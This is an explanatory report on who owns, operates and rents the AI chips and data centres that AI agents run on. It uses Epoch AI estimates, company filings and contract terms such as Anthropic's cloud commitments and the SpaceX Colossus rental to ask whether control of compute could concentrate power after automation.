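# Who controls the computing power that AI agents run on, and why it may decide who holds power after automation

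## What does it mean to control the compute that AI agents run on?

Compute is the capacity of the specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI models. The chips fill large data centres, the biggest of which draw as much electricity as a city and cost tens of billions of dollars. AI systems now do some of the work that people used to do, so AI governance researchers have begun to ask whether control of compute could bring the kind of economic and political power that control of land or factories once brought. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs list unequal access to AI hardware among the main ways a small group could gain lasting power over the majority.

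The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines compute broadly, as the hardware, software and infrastructure that AI systems need. For the question of who holds power, it is more useful to count only AI chips that are installed and switched on, because chips in a warehouse, or in a data center still waiting for its substation, can't run AI agents.

### Chips, models and agents

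An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple calculations at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed for computer graphics, and Nvidia is by far the largest seller. Google designs its own, the tensor processing unit (TPU), and Amazon designs one called Trainium.

An AI data centre is a group of buildings full of such chips, with the equipment to power and cool them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, reports in *What you need to know about AI data centers* that one standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs in a cabinet a little over two metres tall and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as an ordinary data-centre rack. Air cannot remove that much heat, so operators pump liquid through metal plates fixed to the chips.

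The chips run a model, a program whose behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers called weights. To set the weights, the developer feeds the model huge amounts of text and other data, and an algorithm adjusts them when the model makes mistakes. Bengio and colleagues report that the heaviest stage of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Ostrovsky estimates in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that training a recent leading model takes around 10^26 calculations. If every person on Earth did one calculation a second, they would need about 400 million years to finish. Developers use several times that amount of computing on experiments and models they never release.

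Inference means running the finished model to do work. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word, and it must do a new round of calculations for every token it writes. A single chatbot reply takes something like 100 trillion calculations. That is a tiny fraction of what training takes, but every reply requires more computation. The same chips can often be used for either training or inference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and research (including training).

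An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, using software tools, with little human direction. An agent asked to fix a fault in a program might read the files, change one, run the tests, read the errors and try again. Each step is another round of inference on a longer input, so agents use far more compute than chatbots do. An agent exists only while chips are running it, unlike a robot, which a firm buys once and then has. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, but running a second copy at full speed takes a second share of chip time. This is the basic reason to think compute might limit how much work AI can do.

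Transformative AI here means AI that can do most economically valuable work, with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. No existing system meets that description, and the argument about compute mostly concerns what would happen if one did.

### The layers beneath one request

Suppose a company in New York asks an OpenAI agent to find a fault in its payroll software, and OpenAI runs the job in Abilene, Texas. The distance hardly matters, because Epoch AI calculates that a signal covers it in about 12.5 milliseconds, while a leading model needs around ten seconds to write a thousand words. Abilene is the flagship site of Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre programme involving OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the investment company SoftBank.

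The electricity comes partly from the Texas grid, through the utility AEP Texas, and partly from a gas plant on the campus, according to *Lancium*, an entry in Baxtel's directory of data centres. The company Lancium supplied the land and the power connection. Another company, Crusoe, built the data centre and said it would own and develop it (Crusoe, 2024). Crusoe shared the cost through a $15 billion joint venture with funds run by the asset manager Blue Owl and with the investment firm Primary Digital Infrastructure (Crusoe, 2025). The technology commentator Siegler adds that JPMorgan lent to the venture and that Oracle took a 15-year lease on the site.

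Oracle then filled the buildings with Nvidia chips, which it owns and rents to OpenAI as a cloud service (computing capacity that customers use over a network without owning the machines). Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimated in November 2026 that the site had cost $31.2 billion and that all eight buildings were in operation. OpenAI owns the weights of the model that the New York company uses. If the company had bought its agent through another firm's software, that firm would be one more layer on top.

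Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, describes AI as a "five-layer cake" of energy, chips, cloud data centres, models and applications, Quartz reported. At Abilene, even a single layer has several owners. Google, by contrast, designs its own chips, owns data centres, runs a cloud business and trains its own models, so a request to its agent can pass through most of the layers without leaving the company. However, Google relies on outside firms to manufacture its chips.

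### Ways of controlling compute

Abilene involves so many parties that the question of who controls its compute has no single answer, so it helps to ask what each party could do or prevent.

An owner of chips, such as Oracle, can choose its tenants and its price, refuse to renew a lease, or keep the capacity for itself. It can also borrow against the hardware, which gives lenders a claim if it fails to pay. Epoch AI notes that some sites that appear to belong to one company are jointly owned with outside investors. During a lease, what the owner can do depends on the lease's terms. SpaceX, which acquired Elon Musk's AI company xAI, rents compute to the AI developer Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported Musk's statement that SpaceX "reserves the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI acts in ways that harm humanity, but the formal press release contained no such clause.

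Operating a data centre is different from owning the machines in it. The operator's staff hold the passwords and keys, and can see how much power each hall draws, cut a network connection or shut down a rack. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) treats these powers as the core of control, which it describes as the ability to observe a system, make and check decisions about it, and act on those decisions within local limits. An owner or government without that ability has to ask someone else to carry out its orders.

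OpenAI uses the chips at Abilene under a contract. While such a contract lasts, the tenant can run its own models on the chips and keep competitors off them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use, so their businesses depend on these rights, which vary a good deal. Some last only a short time. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* put the base term of the SpaceX contract at 180 days. Others limit how a developer can use the chips. When Amazon, Google or Microsoft sells access to a developer's model through its own cloud, the developer may earn revenue from those chips but be unable to move them to research, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). A tenant also has no control over capacity it hasn't signed for. OpenAI planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts but changed its mind, and Microsoft then made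 a deal with Crusoe for the adjacent 900-megawatt site, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026).

Governments have legal authority over all of these companies, on two main grounds. A state can claim jurisdiction over what happens on its territory and over what its citizens and companies do abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure how often these grounds give different governments a claim on the same data centre. Of 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, US companies operated 18% by number, but 48% by value of investment. The US government can therefore have a legal claim on a data centre in another country, alongside the host government. The 48% is a rough figure, because the paper uses investment as a stand-in for computing capacity and identifies no operator for about half the projects. The paper also stresses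 that jurisdiction is only a claim, and that whether a government can compel access to data or restrict the use of compute depends on its enforcement power, the company's cooperation and international agreements.

Suppliers also have some control over compute. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia accounted for 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026 and that Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors. A supplier has more control when customers need its product continuously rather than once. If a chipmaker stops selling to a customer, it can prevent that customer from expanding, but the chips already installed keep working. A utility that cuts off power can halt a site the same day unless the site has its own generators, which is one attraction of on-site gas. Export controls, government rules on which chips may go to which countries, mostly work by blocking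 sales. Richardson and colleagues argue that rules on data-centre operators could complement them, because operators can act on chips that have already arrived.

Most of these are powers to stop something. AEP Texas, Crusoe, Oracle and the US government could each interrupt or hinder the work at Abilene, but an electric utility cannot make the chips run a different model or take on a different job. Day to day, OpenAI decides what the agents there do. Compute is probably a source of power in its own right only if its holder can direct the work and nobody else can easily cut it off.

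### Measuring compute

Compute is commonly measured in two units, one of which, the H100-equivalent, measures speed. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that can do 1,979 trillion operations a second at 8-bit precision (a coarse but fast kind of arithmetic). Researchers convert any other chip to H100-equivalents by dividing its rated speed by that number. Google's TPUv7 is rated about 2.3 times as fast as the H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. These ratings are manufacturers' peak speeds, and real workloads run slower.

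A data centre's size is measured by the electrical power it can draw, in gigawatts (billions of watts). Some announcements count only the power for computing equipment ("IT power"), while others count power for the whole facility, which according to Epoch AI is 20–50% higher because of cooling and other overheads. Abilene, for example, has 824 megawatts of IT power and 1.2 gigawatts of total facility power. Actual consumption averages 60–80% of capacity.

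OpenAI has disclosed its capacity in gigawatts for three consecutive years, and Epoch AI converted those figures into H100-equivalents. The last column gives the ratio of the two.

| End of year | OpenAI's capacity (gigawatts) | Estimated H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 103,000 | about 515,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 386,000 | about 640,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1,743,000 | about 920,000 |

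So 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 was about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of roughly 1.25 to 2.2 million. The 2023 ratio of compute to power is especially imprecise because OpenAI's figures seem to be rounded to the nearest tenth of a gigawatt. The ratio rises because each generation of chips does more calculations per watt. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 needs about 1,453 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment. Its successor, the GB200, needs 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents. A gigawatt of H100s therefore gives about 690,000 H100-equivalents, and a gigawatt of GB200s about 1.2 million. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 mixed the two generations, so its ratio fell in between. Two companies with equal gigawatts can have quite unequal compute if one bought its chips later.

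Epoch AI estimated that AI chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were operating worldwide at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together were probably using the equivalent of fewer than 4 million.

### The argument from compute to power

Every working agent uses chip time, so the compute in operation limits how many agents can work at once. The argument is that if agents become able to do most jobs for less than people cost, employers will use them in place of workers and spend the money that used to go to wages on AI services. That money would then pass down through the layers, from the New York company to OpenAI, from OpenAI to Oracle, and from Oracle to Crusoe and Nvidia.

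Workers would lose bargaining power as well as wages. They can strike, resign or refuse an order, and this has given employers and rulers a reason to keep them reasonably content. Stead and Hobbs call the loss of this leverage "human redundancy", and extend the term to soldiers and officials, whose cooperation governments have always needed. Employers would lose some control too, since a firm whose workforce runs on rented chips depends on whoever allots the chips. Those who control compute would gain the income and bargaining power that workers had, along with much of the say that employers had over what work gets done. Stead and Hobbs describe how such a concentration of power could come about, but don't estimate how likely it is.

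The argument could fail in several ways. For one, compute may not be what limits the number of useful agents. If better methods keep cutting the compute a task needs, and capable open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) are available, a modest number of chips might be enough for most purposes. But so far, as Ostrovsky observed about energy, larger models and growing demand have more than used up the savings from efficiency.

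It's also possible that agents will mostly work alongside people, because jobs contain tasks that agents do badly and some customers will want a human. People would then keep some of their wages and leverage.

Even if agents replace workers, the owners of compute may not keep the gains. Competition between many data-centre companies would push the price of renting compute down towards cost, and the benefit would pass to their customers or to the suppliers of whatever remained scarce (perhaps the best models, chip factories or power). Control also doesn't need to end up in one place. The Abilene arrangement divides it among half a dozen parties, most of whom could obstruct the others.

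Finally, Oracle's title to a million H100-equivalents in Texas depends on the state, through courts that enforce it and police who protect the site. A government that taxed compute heavily, rationed it or took it over would redirect both the income and the power that come from it, whoever owned or leased the chips.

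## Who owns the world's AI chips and data centres?

Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle own most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that these five American companies, called "hyperscalers" because of the scale of their data centres, held 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter of the world total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holding at around 5 million H100-equivalents, of which almost 4 million were its own TPUs. All the companies in China together held just over 5%.

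Epoch AI's ownership estimates stop at the end of 2025, and it had published no later quarter by the end of November 2026. World compute was likely to grow two- to threefold during 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If so, between half and two thirds of the compute existing at the end of 2026 is too new for the estimates to cover. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is about half of Google's TPU stock at the end of 2025. Google may not own all of these chips, because Broadcom also planned to sell TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic.

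### How the estimates work

Few companies publish a full count of their AI chips, so Epoch AI uses chip sellers' revenue and average prices to estimate how many chips each seller delivered, then divides the chips among buyers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how this is done for Nvidia, whose chips provide most of the world's AI compute. Nvidia has told investors several times that large cloud companies account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Bloomberg's analysts estimated that, through January 2025, Microsoft accounted for 19% of Nvidia's total revenue, Meta for 9.3%, Amazon for 7.5% and Google for 5.6%. Omdia, a research firm, counted chips instead and got similar proportions, with 485,000 going to Microsoft in 2024 and 224,000 to Meta.

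Most of these analyst figures stop in early 2025, so the researchers used their judgement to adjust them for the rest of the year. For example, Meta had been buying about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre products. If that share had stayed fixed in 2025, Nvidia chips would have taken up a shrinking part of Meta's budget during an AI boom, which seemed wrong, so the researchers raised the share to about 13%. Chips that a company designs for itself are easier to assign to an owner. The researchers assign every TPU to Google and every Trainium to Amazon, which is why the hyperscalers can own 71% of compute while making up only a little over half of Nvidia's sales.

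Not all the chips that have been sold are running, because Nvidia often records a sale when it delivers to a server manufacturer, and the finished machines may not be installed for weeks or months after that. About 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025. The estimate that 16 million of them were operating assumes a typical delay of one quarter. Epoch AI calculates that a delay of two quarters would reduce the figure to about 12 million. The difference is this large because the stock roughly tripled in 2025, so much of it was only a few months old.

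These estimates are quite uncertain. The 90% range for Google's TPUs alone runs from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, and the figure for Oracle's Nvidia purchases in 2024 rests on one firm's estimate. Epoch AI leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, which are few compared with Google's and Amazon's. It also warns that two chips with the same rated speed can differ in memory and software, so equal numbers of H100-equivalents may not do equal work. Only very large errors would overturn the finding that five companies own most of the compute, but differences of a few percentage points aren't reliable.

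Some sources give lower figures for the hyperscalers' share, probably because of a counting error. An Epoch AI newsletter of April 2026 put the share at "about two-thirds", up from about 60% at the start of 2024. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records a correction that month. The researchers had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, under both Oracle and "Other", which inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents. The five companies own about 14.2 million, which is 71% of the corrected total of 20 million but 68%, or about two-thirds, of the inflated 21 million. Claims of "over 60%" probably rely on the same uncorrected data.

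### Owners and users

Epoch AI counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them, so OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear in its ownership data. In September 2026, it published separate estimates of use for the five AI developers with the most compute. The table shows both ownership and use, in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Company | Owned, end of 2025 | Used by its AI developers, December 2025 | 90% range for use |
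|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Google DeepMind) | about 5 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Meta (Meta Superintelligence Labs) | about 2.3 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together | about 7 | no estimate | – |
| SpaceX (its AI unit, formerly xAI) | about 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |
| OpenAI | almost none | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Anthropic | almost none | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Companies in China | about 1 | no estimate | – |
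| Everyone else | about 4 | no estimate | – |

The figures for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle and for "everyone else" come from subtracting the other owners' figures from the total. The ownership column mostly counts chips sold, while the use column counts chips in operation, so the two don't match exactly.

OpenAI's median is higher than Google DeepMind's, but the ranges overlap so much that either could have been ahead. OpenAI's figure is better grounded because it comes from the company's own disclosures. Epoch AI also checked it against OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion of cloud spending in 2025 and got almost the same answer (1.64 million).

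Anthropic's figure is less reliable because it starts from an OpenAI memo to investors that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in how the two companies compared. The memo implies that Anthropic had about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet it reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud compute in 2025. This may be because Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips than OpenAI paid for Nvidia's. Physical evidence gives some support to the memo's higher figure. Two Amazon campuses that mainly or wholly serve Anthropic held roughly 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Anthropic also rented many chips elsewhere.

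Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That was more than its cloud bill for all of 2025. Its compute spending is rising about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold.

### What the rest of the compute did

The five developers' medians add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the 16 million probably in operation at the end of 2025. With the longer installation delay, only 12 million would be running, and the developers' share would be just over half. Frontier developers started the boom in AI chips yet used so little of the total, and much of the reason lies within Google and Meta.

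Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers, including companies that pay to use its Gemini models. DeepMind shares the other half with Google's internal systems, including those that choose adverts. Epoch AI guesses that slightly under half of the total went to DeepMind-related work, including Gemini for cloud customers. Outside analysts thought that frontier AI and recommendation systems each used about half of Meta's compute in mid-2025. Recommendation systems decide, for example, which posts and adverts a person sees on Instagram. The largest now use the same kind of neural network as language models and run for billions of people.

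Nobody has a full breakdown of the remainder. Some of it went to language-model developers with fewer resources and to companies running open-weight models, and some to models for images, video, biology and robotics. Microsoft also ran OpenAI's models for its own customers, on chips that probably don't appear in OpenAI's total. Including those chips could have raised that total by up to about a quarter. Microsoft and Amazon also have their own AI laboratories, and it is unclear how much compute those use.

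This gives the big owners a reserve of compute that OpenAI and Anthropic lack. Google owned about three times as much compute as DeepMind used, and could move capacity to agents if running them came to pay better than ranking adverts or renting out chips. The move would cost Google money, since adverts bring in most of its income and cloud customers have contracts, but it wouldn't need to persuade another company to sell it the chips.

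### What the owners are spending

Companies' capital spending (money for long-lived assets such as buildings and servers) is a more current guide to who is adding compute. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects the 2026 forecasts of the four biggest spenders. The 2025 figures below are from Epoch AI.

| Company | Spent in 2025 | Forecast for 2026, made in January | Forecast for 2026, made in October |
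|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | over $110 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | about $90 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | about $110 billion | over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $72 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

The October forecasts total between $720 and $740 billion. Oracle spent less, about $35 billion in the four quarters to November 2025, but that was roughly triple its 2024 spending. *AI data center build advances at full speed* (Arnold, 2026) put the 2026 spending of the world's 14 largest listed data-centre operators at close to $750 billion, so a handful of companies account for nearly all of that spending.

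These totals include more than AI chips. Amazon spends a large minority of its budget on warehouses and other retail infrastructure, and Google spent about 35% of its technical budget in the third quarter of 2026 on data centres rather than the servers and networks inside them. Together, the four companies spent over $210 billion in that quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

They are running short of cash to do it. Fitzgerald calculates that the four had $62 billion of free cash flow (operating cash left after capital spending) over the latest twelve months, down from $209 billion a year before. In the third quarter it was negative for Amazon, Google and Meta. One result is that outside investors own more of the computing infrastructure the hyperscalers use. Meta, for instance, is taking only a 20% stake in data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion,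 and will lease the sites once they open. Google has begun to rent as well. S&P Global (2026) reported that Google's parent, Alphabet, was supplementing its own infrastructure with more expensive capacity from other cloud companies because it couldn't build fast enough.

Financiers are also backing the developers more directly. According to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, Broadcom said it was working with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone on more than 20 gigawatts of compute for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. Broadcom also said it had closed a first $35 billion of funding in June.

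### The largest sites and the smaller clouds

The largest known AI data centre in late November 2026 was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which SpaceX shares with Anthropic and the coding-software company Cursor. Epoch AI estimates that it had 1,246 megawatts of power for computing equipment and 1.475 million H100-equivalents, more than Anthropic was using in total a year earlier. Abilene was second, with about 1.02 million H100-equivalents. Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves Anthropic, had 818,000, and Meta's Prometheus and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta had about 770,000 each.

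The ranking changes quickly. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still ranked New Carlisle above Colossus 2 on 6 November. According to the same page, about one in five power estimates is off by more than a factor of 1.4, which is enough to reorder much of the list. The record for compute at one site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024.

Five different companies own these five sites. Google owns the most compute overall but none of them. In Epoch AI's site data, Google's compute is spread over more than a dozen campuses, most with between 50,000 and 350,000 H100-equivalents. In September 2026, the 86 sites mapped in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* held an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. The rest was at unmapped sites, many of them probably small.

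Some AI computing power belongs to "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. CoreWeave is the best known, and has supplied OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Its site in Denton, Texas, had about 130,000 H100-equivalents in March 2026. Fluidstack had about 110,000 at Lake Mariner in May, for Anthropic and the Abu Dhabi company G42, and Nscale had about 32,000 in Sines, Portugal, for Microsoft. Neoclouds are independent, but much larger companies often use the capacity they own. Microsoft also rents chips from neoclouds and then rents them out to its own customers.

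The neoclouds may be catching up a little. Nvidia reported that customers other than the hyperscalers led its growth in the quarter to January 2026. But the later jump in TPU shipments probably favoured Google, so it's hard to tell whether the hyperscalers' combined share has risen or fallen since.

### Who owns the owners

All five hyperscalers are listed companies, so their owners include many people with pensions or savings. Fund managers such as Vanguard and BlackRock, which hold shares on savers' behalf and usually cast the votes, are among the largest shareholders in each company. At Microsoft and Amazon, every share carries one vote, and no single shareholder comes close to a majority. Oracle also gives each share one vote, but its co-founder Larry Ellison owns about 40% of the company, which makes him very hard to outvote.

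The founders of Google and Meta hold special shares that carry ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta with less than 15% of the shares. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have just over half the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Elon Musk has a majority of the votes at SpaceX. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute, and SpaceX had roughly another 3% at the end of 2025. If Page and Brin vote together, these four people can choose the boards of companies that own more than a third of the total.

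When a founder holds a majority of the votes, the other shareholders can't replace the board if they dislike how the company uses its compute. In late 2025 Zuckerberg turned Meta sharply towards frontier AI and promised its new laboratory "industry-leading levels of compute", and the other shareholders could not have voted to stop him. A founder's control over the chips is still limited by the directors' legal duties to the other shareholders and by contracts with customers and lenders.

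## Do AI companies that rent their compute control it?

Anthropic runs its AI agents almost entirely on other companies' chips. In the first half of 2026 it spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, but only $482 million on property and equipment. By 30 June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) takes these figures from Anthropic's Form S-1, the prospectus a company files before selling shares to the American public. Anthropic filed the form on 26 October 2026 and amended it in November. The filing is probably the most detailed public account of what an AI developer gets and gives up by renting compute.

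### Minimum payments and ways out

Under its cloud contracts, Anthropic has to pay Google a minimum of $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion. It must pay even if it doesn't use the capacity, but only as the suppliers deliver it, according to Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026). Anthropic can end any of the three contracts if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026). It can also cancel certain batches of capacity under the Microsoft contract if Microsoft fails to deliver them.

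A supplier can borrow against a customer's guaranteed minimum payment, so Anthropic gets capacity that might not otherwise have been built. But because Anthropic has promised Google $121.3 billion, it can't credibly threaten to take that business to Amazon if it dislikes how Google treats it.

The 10 November amendment put Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations at $900.9 billion, of which $70.7 billion is due in the year after 30 September 2026. The last payments are due in 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

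Some of the compute Anthropic has ordered may never be delivered. About $213.8 billion in the amendment of 2 November came from agreements that included termination rights or depended on a supplier finding money, buildings or official approval. For example, *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that $34.9 billion of the order lapses if Lambda, a neocloud, fails to secure a lease on its facility. Nearly all of the $213.8 billion falls due after September 2027, so the uncertainty affects Anthropic's compute in 2028 and beyond much more than in 2027.

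Many of Anthropic's own customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026). If they left in large numbers, Anthropic would still owe its suppliers the minimum payments, and if it missed one, the suppliers would have an ordinary commercial reason to cut it off. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said the company guards against this by planning around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile.

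### Leasing chips directly

Google, Amazon and Microsoft both supply Anthropic with compute and compete with it. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn about its business from the capacity it orders, Forlini reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026).

To depend less on the companies it rents computing power from, Anthropic has begun to lease chips itself and place them in dedicated buildings, an approach it calls Anthropic Direct. Partners find the land and power and run the site. In St. Francisville, Louisiana, for example, Hut 8, a bitcoin miner that now develops AI data centres, is building a campus. Fluidstack will lease and operate it, and Anthropic will supply Google's TPU chips, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The campus will draw 330 megawatts and should start running in the second quarter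 of 2027.

Anthropic secures the building early and chooses the chips later, when it knows better what it needs. Its chip leases run for five years and total $125.2 billion in rent, and suppliers are lending it much of the money. Broadcom, for instance, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes (in effect, IOUs) in place of rent. The interest on these notes is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash each quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

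Anthropic has more control at a site like this than in Google's cloud. It picks the hardware, and Fluidstack isn't developing a rival to Anthropic's model, Claude, that could need the same chips. Still, Fluidstack's staff could switch the machines off, and whoever owns the chips could presumably take them back if Anthropic stopped paying rent. Anthropic also needs Google and Broadcom for new TPUs. The first Direct site opened only in 2026, so cloud companies probably still supply most of Anthropic's compute.

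### OpenAI's contracts

AIStockWire estimates that OpenAI has signed contracts for slightly more compute than Anthropic ($730.4 billion versus $671.5 billion), but OpenAI has published much less about the terms. AIStockWire counts the face value of signed contracts, which gives a lower total for Anthropic than Anthropic's own filing does.

| Tenant | Supplier | Size of commitment | Who can end it |
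|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Google | at least $121.3 billion | Anthropic, after a serious breach |
| Anthropic | Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | Anthropic, after a serious breach |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | Anthropic, after a serious breach or for some undelivered capacity |
| Anthropic | SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | either side, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
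| OpenAI | Oracle | about $300 billion | little disclosed |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | $250 billion | little disclosed |
| OpenAI | Amazon | about $138 billion | little disclosed |

The last figure is AIStockWire's total for Amazon minus Anthropic's minimum. Anthropic's suppliers may have their own termination rights, but outsiders can't easily tell because Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements it filed.

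OpenAI's history with Microsoft shows how much an exclusive supplier can hold back a company that rents its compute. Until January 2025, Microsoft had the exclusive right to provide OpenAI's cloud computing, and The New York Times reported in 2024 that OpenAI's staff were complaining they didn't have enough. Microsoft then agreed to let OpenAI buy new capacity elsewhere, but only if Microsoft had first declined to supply it. Microsoft gave up this right of first refusal in October 2025, in the same restructuring in which OpenAI promised to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI has since spread its orders across more suppliers, and signed with Amazon in February 2026.

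Microsoft used its position most forcefully in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him, and to give them the computing power to continue their work. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to accept, and within five days the board agreed to bring Altman back. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models mattered too, but few other companies could have offered enough computing power for an entire AI laboratory.

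### The Colossus 1 rental

SpaceX's data centre Colossus 1, in Memphis, holds about 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, equivalent to roughly 300,000 H100s. Musk's AI company built it in 2024 to train its model, Grok. By May 2026 the company had moved training to Colossus 2, and Grok had too few users to fill the older site. Fortune cites an estimate that Grok earned less than $1 billion a year, while Anthropic was on track for more than $40 billion and was short of chips. SpaceX rented all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic.

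Musk had called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil" earlier in the year. After spending time with the company's team, he wrote that "no one set off my evil detector", according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*.

SpaceX described the terms in its share prospectus that month (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either company could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. The quoted passage includes no requirement to give a reason.

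The companies then signed further deals, which will cost Anthropic about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. According to Anthropic's filing, neither side can give notice immediately. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that either side can first give notice on one agreement in January 2027, which could end it by early April, and on the other in March, which could end it by the end of May. Once SpaceX can give notice, it won't need a reason to end the agreements, so the right Musk claims to take back the compute if Anthropic's AI harms humanity will hardly matter.

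SpaceX would lose a lot of revenue if it ended the deal. A single customer, which it doesn't name, provided $5.03 billion of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or 34.5% of the total. Bloomberg has reported that the customer is Anthropic. In the same quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion, about half of its compute spending, on short-term commitments with a supplier it doesn't name. If these are the same payments, Anthropic also relies on SpaceX for a large part of its computing capacity, though probably less than half, because Anthropic says short-term compute costs significantly more than the same capacity under multi-year contracts.

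Anthropic may well be the one to end its compute contracts with SpaceX. It says it plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as its dedicated sites open, and Cape Fear Advisors expects it to replace the SpaceX contracts first.

### What an owner can do to a tenant

The simplest thing an owner of compute can do is decline to sell more. Google is not obliged to supply Anthropic beyond the contracts they have already signed, and it is so short of capacity that it rents some from other clouds. It has to decide whether each new batch of TPUs goes to its own Gemini models or to customers. Anthropic says it arranges compute 12 to 18 months before it can use it, so a refusal would do little harm at first. But a year or two later, Anthropic might have to turn customers away or train a smaller model than its competitors.

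Owners can also charge more when a contract ends or a tenant needs extra chips quickly. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen by about 30% that year, and thought demand from Anthropic and OpenAI was the most likely cause. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third. It attributed the loss mainly to the cost of short-term compute and to a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations.

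Debt is one of several things that restrain owners. Suppliers and their partners have borrowed heavily to build for these tenants, and lenders are counting on their rent. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a company that bought Google's chips to lease to Anthropic has about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. If Anthropic collapsed, Broadcom would lose a customer and a great deal of money.

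Anthropic has also made itself harder for suppliers to pressure by spreading its work across four families of chips. It spent years developing software that assigns each job to a type of chip and a cloud. No single supplier could stop all of its agents, although suddenly losing one would probably overload the others.

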